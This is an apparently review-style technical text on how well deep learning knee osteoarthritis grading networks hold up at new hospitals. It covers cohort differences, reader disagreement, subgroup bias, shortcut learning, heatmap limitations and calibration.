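X-ray machines differ in resolution, exposure and image processing, and staff differ in how they position the patient. OAI and MOST films show the knee bent to a fixed angle. Domingues, Araujo and colleagues (*Development of a convolutional neural network for diagnosing osteoarthritis*, 2023) trained a network on fixed-flexion films from a Brazilian cohort and warned against extending their results to ordinary clinics, where the usual view is AP with a straight leg. A network trained only on bent-knee films has not learned how a worn knee looks with the leg straight.

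Routine hospital archives also contain images that research cohorts exclude. In *Constructing a Clinical Radiographic Knee Osteoarthritis Database Using Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Lenskjold, Brejnebøl and colleagues (2024) processed six years of knee X-rays from a Copenhagen hospital. Besides a program to grade the knees, they needed others to recognise the view, metal implants and markers on the film, and people still had to check 16.0% of the images.

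Hospital patients also differ from research volunteers. Research cohorts choose volunteers by age and risk, and the volunteers agree to return for years. Hospital patients include people outside those age limits and people with other joint diseases or earlier operations.

The mix of grades affects how far a doctor can rely on a positive result. Suppose a network recognises 90% of knees with grade 2 or higher and correctly clears 90% of the rest. In the public OAI release, where 42.5% of knees are grade 2 or higher, 87% of its positive results would be right. At a site where only 18% of knees are grade 2 or higher, 66% of the same network's positive results would be right. In Domingues and colleagues' cohort of university and research staff, 18.1% of participants had radiographic osteoarthritis.

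A network can score lower at a new hospital because readers there grade differently, even when the images look exactly like its training data. In the Brazilian study, the study's radiologist and an outside reader, who had also graded films for Framingham and MOST, judged whether the same knees had osteoarthritis. Kappa between them was 0.755, while the radiologist's kappa on repeat readings was 0.891. Part of the gap probably comes from the two readers differing on what counts as a definite osteophyte. A network trained on the outside reader's MOST grades would score lower in Brazil for the same reason, and one could not tell from the score alone whether it had misread the knees or only disagreed with the new reader.

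### Why OAI to MOST is a mild test

Most external tests train on OAI and test on MOST, or the reverse. The patients and clinics are new to the model, but both datasets come from US research cohorts that used the same standing fixed-flexion view and the same Boston reading group, so positioning and grading habits hardly change.

*Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* (Gillani, von Eisenhart‐Rothe and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of networks that predict whether a knee will get worse. Only nine studies tested on independent data, and eight of those used MOST. Another five counted a held-out OAI clinic as external, which Gillani and colleagues reject because OAI's clinics share protocols and quality control. They also warn that developers may be tuning models to the peculiarities of OAI and MOST images because the same two cohorts are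 used so often.

The forecasting models had a median AUC of 0.75 in external tests and 0.81 in internal tests, but these medians cover different sets of models, so the results for single models are more useful. One X-ray model fell from 0.81 on OAI to 0.79 on MOST, another fell from 0.69 to 0.64, and a third rose from 0.750 to 0.764. An X-ray model tested on 274 private images fell from 0.81 to 0.71. This larger drop fits the idea that MOST is the easier test, though some models that also used MRI dropped far more on MOST.

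Developers can weaken the test further by using the second cohort to choose the model. Tiulpin and colleagues trained their two-branch network on MOST and tested it on OAI, but they had chosen among versions of the network by comparing scores on other OAI images, so the kappa of 0.83 does not come from a strictly external test.

Lee and colleagues trained and adjusted their four-network system on OAI without using MOST, and it graded 75.7% of 17,040 MOST images correctly. The sensitivities show that this figure is the share of all images, although Alkhatatbeh and colleagues describe it as an average over the five grades.

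| Grade | MOST images | Graded correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,148 | 84% |
| 1 | 2,689 | 43% |
| 2 | 3,024 | 71% |
| 3 | 2,922 | 81% |
| 4 | 1,257 | 96% |

These figures average 75.6% when weighted by the number of images and 75.0% when unweighted. The article originally gave 46% for grade 1 and 93% for grade 4, but Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) changed these to 43% and 96% in *Correction*.

Lee and colleagues give no accuracy for the final system on OAI, so their study doesn't show whether accuracy dropped on MOST. With the same sensitivity for each grade and the grade mix of the public OAI release, the system's accuracy would be about 73%, slightly above the 70% to 71% that other networks reach in patient-level tests within OAI. The system therefore seems to have lost little accuracy on MOST.

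The weighting of the four networks helps to explain this. Two networks leaned towards higher grades and scored 62.0% and 63.6% on MOST, while the two that leaned lower scored 71.7% and 72.8%. The team had doubled the weight of the lower-leaning pair after looking at OAI validation images. The best weighting depends on where readers draw the line between grades. The same group had read the X-rays in both cohorts, and the weighting carried over to MOST, but it might not have suited another hospital. The team also standardised brightness with an average that apparently included the MOST test images, a small leak that probably had little effect.

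### Tests on hospital X-rays

Vaattovaara, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *Kellgren-Lawrence grading of knee osteoarthritis using deep learning*, trained a network on all the films from one US cohort, MOST, and validated it on another, OAI, using data from 3,000 people according to Joseph and colleagues. They tested it on 208 X-rays from a third source, taken in the AP view, which differs from the view in the training films. Three radiologists and an orthopaedic surgeon graded each X-ray, and the mean of their four grades served as the reference.

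The model had a quadratic kappa of 0.820 and a balanced accuracy of 69.3%. Tiulpin and colleagues' network, also trained on MOST, had scored 0.83 and 66.7% on OAI, so the change of view and hospital caused no obvious collapse in performance. On the simpler question of whether a knee was grade 2 or higher, the model had a balanced accuracy of 90.2% and an AUC of 0.967.

The network's sensitivity ranged from 37.2% to 100% across the five grades. For one grade, only 22.7% of the knees that the network assigned to it belonged there.

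Vaattovaara and colleagues conclude that the network is about as accurate as highly experienced readers. They compared it with each reader separately.

| Reader | Quadratic kappa with the network | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology resident | 0.737 | 0.685–0.790 |
| Musculoskeletal radiology fellow | 0.761 | 0.707–0.816 |
| Senior musculoskeletal radiologist | 0.802 | 0.761–0.843 |
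| Orthopaedic surgeon | 0.818 | 0.775–0.860 |

The network agreed better with the more experienced radiologists, as expected if junior readers make more random errors. Showing that it equals an expert would require comparing these figures with how well the experts agreed with one another on the same X-rays. Comparing the network and each reader with the consensus, which is the average of the four readers' grades, would favor the readers, because each reader's own grade is a quarter of it. Averaging can also produce a reference grade that no reader gave, such as 1 when two readers grade a knee 0 and two grade it 2.

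Brejnebøl, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for radiographic knee osteoarthritis*, tested RBknee, a commercial product from the Danish company Radiobotics, on 99 knees from 50 consecutive patients in a Danish hospital's image archive. Consecutive sampling prevents researchers from picking clear-cut cases, but here a research radiographer also checked that the images covered the full range of severity, according to Morton (2022), in *AI tool performs well diagnosing knee osteoarthritis*. Radiobotics had trained the software on fixed-flexion films, while the hospital's were standing PA films without fixed flexion.

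The software matched the consensus of two senior radiologists on 83 of the 99 knees (84%), with a kappa of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.82 to 0.92). The two radiologists' kappa with each other was 0.89. Brejnebøl and colleagues concluded that the software agreed with the consensus as well as the radiologists agreed with each other.

A consensus of two readers is easier to agree with than a single reader, because the two readers' random errors partly cancel out. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation and the readers' errors are independent, an equally skilled third radiologist would agree with the consensus at a kappa of about 0.92. The software's 0.88 is slightly lower, but 99 knees from 50 people are too few to show a difference of this size. The average F1 score was 0.67, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.81. For each grade, F1 combines the share of knees with that grade that the software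 identifies and the share of its calls for that grade that are right. An average so far below 84% means the software did much worse on some grades than on others, probably the rare ones.

The software also gave identical grades when it read the films again, while the radiologists' kappas on repeat readings were 0.96 and 0.94. Most software would do the same, because it performs the same calculation on the same pixels each time. Lenskjold, Brejnebøl and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence tools trained on human-labeled data reflect human biases*, tested a commercial tool more strictly by flipping images so that left knees looked like right knees. The grades for the original and flipped images differed in 20–22% of cases on a 50-patient validation set and in 13.6% of cases in a cohort of 8,273 routine patients, so some grades depended on which side the knee appeared to be on. Lenskjold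 and colleagues suspect that the tool learned this inconsistency from human readers. If so, comparing the tool with readers who have the same habit would make it look better than it is.

Radiobotics, which had an interest in the result, is among the affiliations on the 2022 paper. That is no reason to dismiss the result, but a test by people with no connection to the product would carry more weight.

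In one of Morton's examples, the consensus grade for a 46-year-old woman's knee was 1. The software graded it 2, which counted as a false positive, though four of the six human readers had also graded the knee 2 or higher.

Results on a public collection of 1,650 outside X-rays are harder to interpret because two papers report very different accuracy. In *A Contrastive Domain Adaptation Framework for Knee Osteoarthritis Severity Grading*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small standard network, ResNet-18, on the public OAI release and tested it on 253 of these images. Their reported gains imply a kappa of only about 0.59 before they used any images from the collection for training. Even after training on OAI and collection images together, ResNet-18 graded only about 55% of its test images correctly. *Knee Osteoarthritis Severity Grading Using Contrastive Learning Image Pre-Training*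 reports 76.9% exact accuracy on 1,650 images, apparently the same collection, for another OAI-trained network that had not trained on any of them. That is higher than good networks score on OAI's own images.

The two results can't both be typical of how an OAI-trained network performs on this collection. Liu's low starting figure may be partly due to how the team trained the network. According to Huang and colleagues, Nasef's group attributed failures on outside data partly to training that had not fully converged. The 76.9% also needs an explanation, because the collection would have to be easier to grade than the films the network learned from.

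### KL-FuseNet in Guangzhou

Alkhatatbeh and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of one network's performance on images from its training source and from elsewhere. Their network, KL-FuseNet, passes the whole knee through one convolutional network and the two halves of the image through another, then feeds the combined results to three output layers. The first is trained with an ordinal loss and makes four yes-or-no predictions. The second is trained on labels spread over neighbouring grades and gives a probability for each of the five grades. The third gives the probability of grade 2 or higher. The final grade comes from the four ordinal predictions, using cut-offs chosen to maximise kappa on validation images.

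The team trained the network on OAI and ran it unchanged on 2,295 knees, one per patient, from a hospital in Guangzhou. They reported the unchanged network's results separately for 345 of these knees, which they had set aside to test a later version with local training.

| Test images | Exact accuracy (95% interval) | Average F1 (95% interval) | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAI, 1,239 knees | 70.3% (67.8–72.9) | 0.724 (0.713–0.766) | 0.881 |
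| Guangzhou, all 2,295 | 69.7% (66.0–71.0) | 0.677 (0.662–0.698) | 0.916 |
| Guangzhou, 345 held out | 66.1% (60.5–69.3) | 0.634 (0.598–0.692) | 0.907 |
| Same 345, after local training | 80.0% (70.8–83.1) | 0.783 (0.712–0.811) | 0.950 |

In their summary, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues emphasise the fall from 70.3% to 66.1% as evidence of a gap between sites. However, their intervals for the two figures overlap, and a calculation from the sample sizes puts the true difference anywhere from a ten-point drop to a one-point gain. The full set of 2,295 gives a far more precise estimate, a drop of 0.6 points.

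The 345 knees are part of the 2,295, so subtraction gives the accuracy on the rest. The network graded about 1,600 of the 2,295 correctly, including 228 of the 345. It therefore graded about 1,372 of the other 1,950 correctly, or 70%, the same as on OAI. The 66.1% on the 345 knees looks low by chance, and the gap in the summary is mostly due to chance.

Although accuracy was unchanged, the network performed slightly worse grade for grade on the Guangzhou knees. Grades 3 and 4, on which it does best, made up 32% of those knees and 16% of the OAI test knees. With the same sensitivity for each grade as on OAI, its expected accuracy on the Guangzhou mix would be two to three points higher. The average F1, which gives each grade equal weight, fell from 0.724 to 0.677, and the intervals for the two values do not overlap.

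The drop in F1 seems to be concentrated in grades 2 and 3. On the 345 held-out knees, F1 was 0.812 for grade 0, 0.582 for grade 1 and 0.898 for grade 4, close to or above the OAI figures. Since the average over all five grades was 0.634, grades 2 and 3 must have averaged about 0.44, compared with 0.76 on OAI. This figure is rough because only 108 knees had those grades. But the AUC for detecting grade 2 or higher was still 0.981, the same as on OAI. The network could rank knees by severity nearly correctly and still assign the wrong grades, as one would expect if the Guangzhou readers set the boundaries between grades differently.

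Kappa rose from 0.881 to 0.916 while F1 fell, because the grades in Guangzhou were more spread out. The variance of the grades, calculated from the published counts, is about 1.41 in the OAI release and 2.10 in Guangzhou. If the network uses each grade about as often as the readers do, the mean squared difference expected by chance between its grades and theirs is twice the variance. The observed mean squared difference was about 0.34 in both places, so it was a smaller fraction of the chance value in Guangzhou.

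OAI: 1 − 0.34/2.8 = 0.88

Guangzhou: 1 − 0.34/4.2 = 0.92

The choice of films also favoured the network. The team dropped the 867 films on which its two readers disagreed, while OAI's reference grades include such knees. If a third reader had settled the grades of the dropped films and the network had matched half of them, its accuracy in Guangzhou would have been about 64% instead of 69.7%. No third reader graded them, so the true figure is unknown. The team also excluded blurred films and knees with previous surgery. All the images came from one Philips machine and showed the same fixed-flexion view as OAI's.

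### What local training adds

Alkhatatbeh and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on 1,606 of the Guangzhou films, used another 344 to choose the best version and reset its cut-offs, and tested it on the other 345. It graded 276 correctly (80.0%), up from 228 before fine-tuning. Both versions graded the same knees, and the gain is too large to be chance. The published confidence interval for the 80.0% is oddly lopsided, and a simple calculation from 276 out of 345 gives about 76% to 84%.

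The cause of the gain is less certain. The network may have adapted to the Philips machine, the local patients, the larger share of severe knees or the eight readers' habits. Resetting the cut-offs alone might have produced part of the gain. A hospital would want to know how much, because resetting them needs a few hundred graded films and no retraining. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues did not separate the effects of retraining and resetting the cut-offs, and they say that the minimum number of local films for useful fine-tuning is unknown. Their own set of 2,295 films took more than 6,000 readings, since two people graded each of the 3,162 films.

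The 80.0% is not a reliable estimate of accuracy for all patients in Guangzhou, because the training and test sets include only films whose labels passed the two-reader filter. If the tuned network had matched an adjudicated grade on half of the discarded films, its accuracy over all 3,162 films would be about 72%.

In Liu and colleagues' study, adding 1,152 images from the outside collection to the OAI release for training also raised ResNet-18's kappa on that collection from about 0.59 to 0.81. Their own method, which selects the OAI images most similar to the outside ones at each grade, raised it to 0.86.

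The reverse experiment was less encouraging. A network trained on the outside collection alone had a kappa of about 0.47 on OAI knees. Adding OAI's training images raised it only to 0.68, though Alam and colleagues' network reached 0.863 after training on OAI alone. One plausible reason is that the two sets of readers graded similar knees differently, which gave the network conflicting labels, but the networks and test images also differ, so other causes are possible. If the readers did grade differently, tuning a network to one hospital may make it worse at another. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues report the tuned network's results only for Guangzhou films, so it is unclear how well it would now grade OAI knees.

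### Sex, age, ethnicity and body weight

A network's average performance across a hospital can hide poor results for some groups of patients. *DL Models Show Bias in Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis* (Dargan, 2023) reports a conference poster by Bardia Khosravi and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic, who trained and tested a grading network on OAI. The network graded men's knees more accurately than women's in four of the five grades, with a marked gap at grade 1. The data contained considerably more women than men, so a shortage of women can't explain the difference. Khosravi found that the network's internal features varied more widely in the groups it graded less well, which would make their knees harder to grade.

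The gap between white and non-white patients was smaller, with none at grades 0 and 2 and only a slight one at the other grades. That result comes from OAI, where about 79% of participants are white, and the single non-white category combines groups that may differ.

Lenskjold and colleagues found no evidence of age or sex bias in the 8,273 routine patients. They compared the tool's accuracy with senior radiologists' only on the set of 50 patients, so the finding of no bias probably concerns how consistently the tool graded flipped images. A tool can be equally consistent for men and women but still make more errors for one sex.

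There is very little evidence from outside the research cohorts on how accuracy varies between groups of patients. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Alkhatatbeh and colleagues give results by sex, age, ethnicity or weight. In the Guangzhou test, a network trained mostly on white Americans graded X-rays of Chinese patients, and overall accuracy held up, which is mildly reassuring about ethnicity. But the X-ray machine, the readers, the mix of grades and the selection of films also changed, and any of these could have hidden a loss of accuracy. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues say that a proper assessment needs several hospitals and better records of who the patients are.

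Body weight matters because X-rays scatter more in a thicker leg, so the bones stand out less clearly. Lee and colleagues' program for locating the knee failed on about 30 of nearly 64,000 images, which they attribute to severe obesity or poor filming. Those images seem to have been excluded before grading, so the grading network's accuracy does not count them. None of these studies reports grading accuracy by body mass index, though excess weight is one of the main risk factors for the disease.

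Small external tests include too few knees to answer these questions, even if their developers published the breakdown. The Guangzhou test set has 80 grade 1 knees. If half belonged to women and the network recognised 60% of the women's knees as grade 1, the margin of error on that figure would be about 15 percentage points either way.

A network that matches the Kellgren-Lawrence (KL) grade equally well in every patient group could still lead to unequal treatment, because its grades leave out whatever the KL grade leaves out.

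### Does one good result carry over to the next hospital?

A network that does well on X-rays from one outside hospital may still do poorly at the next. The good result suggests that its skill doesn't depend entirely on quirks of the training data, but the next hospital's films may differ from both the training films and the test films. One such result is therefore not enough to justify selling the software everywhere.

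A good result in Guangzhou shows that the network can handle the differences between OAI and Guangzhou, but not that it will work at every hospital. Both used fixed-flexion films, and the researchers had removed the blurred images and the disputed grades. The result is weak evidence of how the network would perform at a hospital that takes straight-leg films of every patient who comes in. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues cite a network by Zech's team for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.73 on outside data and recovered to 0.87 after training on examples from the new site. Networks can also learn to recognise the hospital from the image and use that as a clue to the diagnosis, which helps only where the hospital and the diagnosis are still linked in the same way.

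Knees are arguably less varied than chests, since a spur or a closed joint space looks much the same in any country. For detecting grade 2 or higher, KL-FuseNet had an AUC of 0.981 on OAI and 0.982 in Guangzhou, and Vaattovaara's network had 0.967 on straight AP films from another source. These figures suggest that the models' ability to rank knees from healthy to worn carries over between sites, at least on films of decent quality.

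Tests at new hospitals support a model's ranking of knees much better than its exact grades. To turn a ranking into grades, the software needs cutoffs that match those of the local readers. In Guangzhou, KL-FuseNet had trouble with grades 2 and 3 even though it ranked knees as well as before. An insurer that requires grade 3 for a knee replacement relies on one of those cutoffs. A pass at one hospital is therefore fairly good evidence that the network will rank knees sensibly at a similar one, but weak evidence that its grade 3 will match that of the next hospital's readers.

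Several tests of the same unchanged product would be better evidence, especially if the sites differed in known ways. RBknee comes closest to having this. Besides the Danish test, researchers ran it at the three European teaching hospitals in the RSNA article, which used three kinds of frontal film. John Carrino, a radiologist quoted there, found its performance across sites and equipment surprising and took it as a sign that such software could be used widely. These hospitals are all in Europe. A clinic elsewhere could have its readers grade a sample of local films before they see the software's answers, then compare where the readers and the software draw the line between grades 2 and 3.

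## Signs that a grade should not be trusted

A hospital can learn how often the software's grades are wrong by comparing them with local readers' grades, but a doctor can't learn from that comparison whether the grade on the screen is wrong, or whether the network based it on the joint at all.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the disease. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (Boland, Goatman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of text added to an image. A network that depends on the text scores well on test images that contain it, but fails at a hospital that doesn't add it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists others, including surgeons' pen marks on skin, the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray, and chest drains. Doctors insert a drain to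 treat a collapsed lung, so a drain strongly predicts that diagnosis, but a network that relies on drains can't help with untreated patients. Some shortcuts are invisible to people. For example, networks can predict a patient's race from images in which experts see no sign of it.

In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 to identify which clinical centre had taken each OAI knee X-ray, and it was right more than 95% of the time. OAI recruited in four cities, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time if the centres were equally large. Patients' characteristics and outcomes also differed significantly between centres, so a model that recognises the centre could use it as a shortcut to predict something about the patient.

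This does not show that a grading network uses the signal. Koback's network learned to recognise centres because that was its task, while a network trained on KL grades will use the centre only if doing so lowers its loss. Suppose that, among knees of grades 1 and 2, 60% are grade 2 at centre A and 40% at centre B. A network that recognises the centre can then reduce its training error by grading a borderline knee 2 if the film comes from A and 1 if it comes from B, so two patients with identical joints would get different grades. For a knee with no joint space left, the centre would make almost no difference.

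KL grades are probably less exposed to this shortcut than patient outcomes, which were Koback's main concern. The same Boston group graded the films from every OAI centre, so the centre predicts the grade only through differences between the patients. The centre is a stronger clue to whether someone gets a knee replacement, because that also depends on local surgeons and insurers. OAI-trained networks also kept most of their accuracy on MOST and in Guangzhou, where recognising an OAI centre could not have helped, so they probably don't depend heavily on the centre. A slight dependence would show up mainly in the middle grades. KL-FuseNet did get worse at grades 2 and 3 in Guangzhou, but the change of readers explains that at least as well.

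External tests can also miss a shortcut that works in both the training data and the test data. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns of this after finding that networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays owed most of their performance to shortcuts. Similarly, if hospitals everywhere tend to take whole-leg films before surgery, a network could use the framing of the image as a sign of severe disease at all of them.

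### Balancing, masking and cropping

Ordinary test scores rarely expose a shortcut, because test images usually contain the same misleading patterns as the training images (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). Developers can instead build a test set in which the suspected shortcut no longer predicts the label. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues did this in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019). Their network detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78, and they compared the fracture patients with increasingly similar patients who had no fracture.

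| Non-fracture patients matched on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random sample) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these plus hospital variables such as the scanner | 0.52 |

Badgeley and colleagues' hip fracture network did no better than chance once they matched the patients with and without fractures on all the available variables. When they ran the same kind of test on another group's hip fracture network, its AUC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables to match on. A KL grader could be tested in a similar way, on a set with the same mix of grades from every centre. If its accuracy fell on that set, the network had probably been using the centre to predict the grade.

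Masking hides the part of the image that shows the disease. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) blocked out the lungs on chest X-rays. Networks trained and tested on these masked images still detected fluid around the lungs with an AUC of at least 0.85. Networks trained on whole images did better when tested on images with the lungs hidden than on images showing only the lungs.

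Training a new network on masked images measures how much information the rest of the image holds, while running an existing network on masked images measures what that network depends on. But a black rectangle is unlike anything in the existing network's training data, so part of any drop in its accuracy may come from the rectangle itself.

Cropping removes labels and markers near the edge of the film without creating such an artificial patch. It cannot remove a signal that runs through the whole picture, such as the sharpness or noise typical of one X-ray machine. To check whether cropping has solved the problem, a developer could train a network like Koback's on the same tight crops that the grader receives and see whether it still recognises the centre.

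### Four controls on one set of knee X-rays

*Deep Learning for Schatzker Classification on Anteroposterior Radiographs* (Na and Ahn, 2026) shows how such tests work together. Na and Ahn trained a ResNet-50 to sort fractures of the top of the shin bone into the six Schatzker types, using a public collection of 421 knee X-rays from 186 patients at one hospital. An expert had outlined the shin bone on each image. Na and Ahn kept each patient's images together and repeated every experiment five times.

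Their first control was a simple statistical model that did not use the X-ray. It used the patient's age, the side of the injury, the number and size of the images, and whether the collection included a CT scan. On the easier question of whether a patient had one of these fractures, its balanced accuracy was 0.814, against 0.833 for the network. With only five repeats, Na and Ahn could not tell the two apart. Doctors order a CT scan when they suspect this kind of fracture, so 126 of the 128 fracture patients had one, compared with 24 of the other 58. The network was not given this information, so it can't have used it. But its score was no evidence that it could recognise a fracture, and Na and Ahn dropped the question.

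They then used only the 128 fracture patients and the six types, where random guessing would score 0.167.

| What the model received | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Patient and file data, no image | 0.177 |
| Outline of the shin bone, no X-ray | 0.213 |
| X-ray with the shin bone erased | 0.257 |
| Whole X-ray | 0.297 |
| Crop around the shin bone | 0.345 |
| Shin bone with everything else erased | 0.367 |

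The network did learn something from the images here, since the model without an image was barely better than chance. The shin bone alone gave a better result than either the rest of the image or the whole X-ray. With the broken shin bone erased, the network still kept half of its margin over chance. Reporting only that test would have wrongly suggested that most of the useful information lay outside the shin bone. Na and Ahn therefore recommend always reporting such tests in pairs.

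The outline of the erased bone may explain some of the remaining performance. Erasing the bone leaves a black hole in the shape drawn by an expert who knew the diagnosis, so the shape itself may hint at the grade. A model given only this shape scored 0.213, beating chance by about half as much as the network given the erased images. But when Na and Ahn gave it a finer version of the shape, it did no better than chance, so the evidence for this explanation is thin.

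The network recognised only 4% of type IV fractures, which affect the inner side of the joint, and assigned 54% of them to types that affect the outer side. Na and Ahn suspected that randomly flipping images left to right during training had taught the network to ignore which side was broken. As a last control, they retrained it without flips. It still assigned 56% to outer-side types, so they withdrew the explanation, even though it had fitted the errors.

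The dataset is small, and the networks were trained separately on each kind of input, so the comparisons show which inputs contain useful information, not which ones a single trained network uses. The method is easy to apply to KL grading. A model given only age, sex, weight and centre would do better than chance, because older and heavier people tend to have higher grades. A network's score should count only to the extent that it exceeds that model's score.

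Such checks take minutes once the network exists, but *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a review of work published between 2010 and 2024, found that most studies in the field neither test for shortcuts nor report on them. Automated tools for detecting shortcuts also need checking. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) combined many detection methods and found that three always raised an alarm on artificial data with no shortcut.

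### How a heatmap is made

Many developers skip these tests and show a heatmap, a coloured overlay meant to show which parts of the image influenced the grade. The usual method is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). It starts from the maps that the network's last convolutional layer produces, one per filter. For a chosen grade, the program calculates how much the grade's score would change if each cell of a map rose slightly. The average of these values over a map is the map's weight:

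wₖ = average over all cells of (change in the grade's score ÷ change in the cell of map k)

Heatmap = max(0, w₁ × map 1 + w₂ × map 2 + …)

Suppose two maps have four cells each. Map 1 holds 3, 0, 1, 0 and has a weight of 0.5. Map 2 holds 0, 2, 2, 0 and has a weight of −0.4, so it counts against the grade. The weighted sum is 1.5, −0.8, −0.3, 0. The program sets the negative values to zero, which leaves only the first cell above zero, so the viewer doesn't see the evidence against the grade. It then enlarges the result to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

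A heatmap is enlarged to fit the X-ray, which makes it look more precise than it is. The ResNet-34 that Tiulpin and colleagues fine-tuned produces a map of 7 by 7 cells for a 130 mm crop, so each cell is about 19 mm wide. A joint space is only a few millimetres high, so one cell can cover the gap and the bone on both sides of it. The map therefore cannot show whether the network responded to narrowing or to sclerosis. Tiulpin's own two-branch network produces 10 by 10 cells for each 55 mm patch, or about 5.5 mm per cell.

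Both networks had a quadratic kappa of 0.83, but their heatmaps differed. ResNet-34 often responded most strongly to the centre of the joint, the surrounding fat or the texture of the bone. The two-branch network's heatmaps highlighted osteophytes at the joint margins. Tiulpin and colleagues concluded that the two-branch network had learned the signs a radiologist uses, while ResNet-34 might be relying on other patterns that correlate with the grade.

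That conclusion is only partly justified. The two-branch network receives patches from the sides of the knee, so its heatmap could never highlight the middle of the joint, whatever it had learned. Its finer grid also makes small spots easier to see. Tiulpin and colleagues judged the maps by eye, from examples that both networks had graded correctly. The comparison does show that a network's kappa is not evidence of what it responds to. Finding out whether ResNet-34 depended on the fat or the bone texture would require masking them and measuring the change in its grades.

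### Why a heatmap on the joint proves little

Developers often argue that a network must be using the joint if its heatmap lies on the joint. *OsteoNet-X*, a paper on detecting osteoporosis from knee X-rays, takes heatmaps on the joint as a sign that the network does not rely on the background. *OA-HybridCNN (OHC)*, a paper on detecting knee osteoarthritis, treats similar maps as proof that its model is effective.

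The argument assumes that the heatmap depends on what the network has learned. Researchers check this by replacing the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and computing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it reflects features of the image, such as strong edges, rather than what the network learned. According to *RoentMod* (2025), several studies have found maps that stay nearly identical, but results vary by method. In *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, maps based on gradients and activations, as Grad-CAM's are, changed as they should. Maps from another method, LeGrad, stayed almost the same (correlation above 0.93) when the network's last block was scrambled, although this changed the predicted disease in a third to two thirds of images. Grad-CAM also passed the check in *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature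 Fusion*.

A map that passes this check may lie on the joint simply because the program has already cropped the image so that the joint is in the middle and little else remains. *Confounder-Matched Deep Learning on Cardiac CT* addresses this problem in heart scans by comparing each heatmap with a random map and with a plain blob in the centre of the image. A heatmap that identifies the important pixels no better than the blob adds no useful information. Knee studies could easily make the same comparison.

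A heatmap can highlight the right region without showing which feature the network used there. Sourget and colleagues demonstrated this with photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose glaucoma from the shape of the optic disc. The size of the disc is not a sign of the disease. But when they slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in only one of the two groups (with or without glaucoma), a network trained on discs alone separated the groups perfectly. A heatmap would highlight the disc whether the network used its size or the signs of glaucoma. In knee X-rays, the noise and sharpness of a particular machine affect every pixel, including those in the joint. A network that relied on these traces of the medical centre could therefore produce a heatmap that looks right.

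Some developers are more careful about what they claim heatmaps show. Zhang and colleagues state that theirs show patterns of attention, not confirmed disease. Raza and colleagues had two musculoskeletal radiologists review 150 test images, but caution that heatmaps don't establish clinical correctness. Radiologists' approval would show only that the heatmaps look plausible, and a network can produce plausible heatmaps while using the wrong feature.

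Heatmaps are more useful as a warning. If the brightest spot lies on a metal screw or a letter at the edge of the film, the doctor has a good reason to ignore the grade. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes another check, in which researchers compare the grader's maps with those of a network trained to recognise the suspected shortcut. A knee study could compare a KL grader's maps with those of Koback's network, but overlap would be hard to interpret if the centre's signature is spread over the whole image.

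### Calibration

Most grading models can report a probability along with the grade. A model is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right. If it gives its chosen grade a probability of 80% on each of a thousand knees, about 800 of those grades should be correct.

To measure calibration, developers sort the test knees by the probability of the chosen grade, divide them into groups, and compare the average probability in each group with the share of correct grades. Suppose that a test of 1,000 knees gives these results:

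| Average stated probability | Knees | Graded correctly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 200 | 42% | 3 points |
| 65% | 300 | 58% | 7 points |
| 90% | 500 | 78% | 12 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of knees: (200 × 3 + 300 × 7 + 500 × 12) ÷ 1,000 = 8.7 points. This network is overconfident, especially when its confidence is highest.

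The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides the five raw scores by one number, T, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

Developers choose the temperature T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on validation images. A T above 1 spreads the probabilities out. For the left knee of the 62-year-old woman used as the training example, the probabilities for grades 0 to 4 were 0.05, 0.42, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.03. With T = 2 they become 0.11, 0.33, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.09. Grade 1 is still the most likely, so accuracy doesn't change. Adding the scores of three identical networks, as Tiulpin's ensemble does, has the same effect as setting T to one third, which makes the stated probabilities too extreme if each network was well calibrated.

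Good calibration alone does not make a model's grades trustworthy. In the public OAI release, where 39% of knees are grade 0, a program that gave every knee a 39% chance of being grade 0 would be perfectly calibrated for that grade but could not tell which knees were grade 0.

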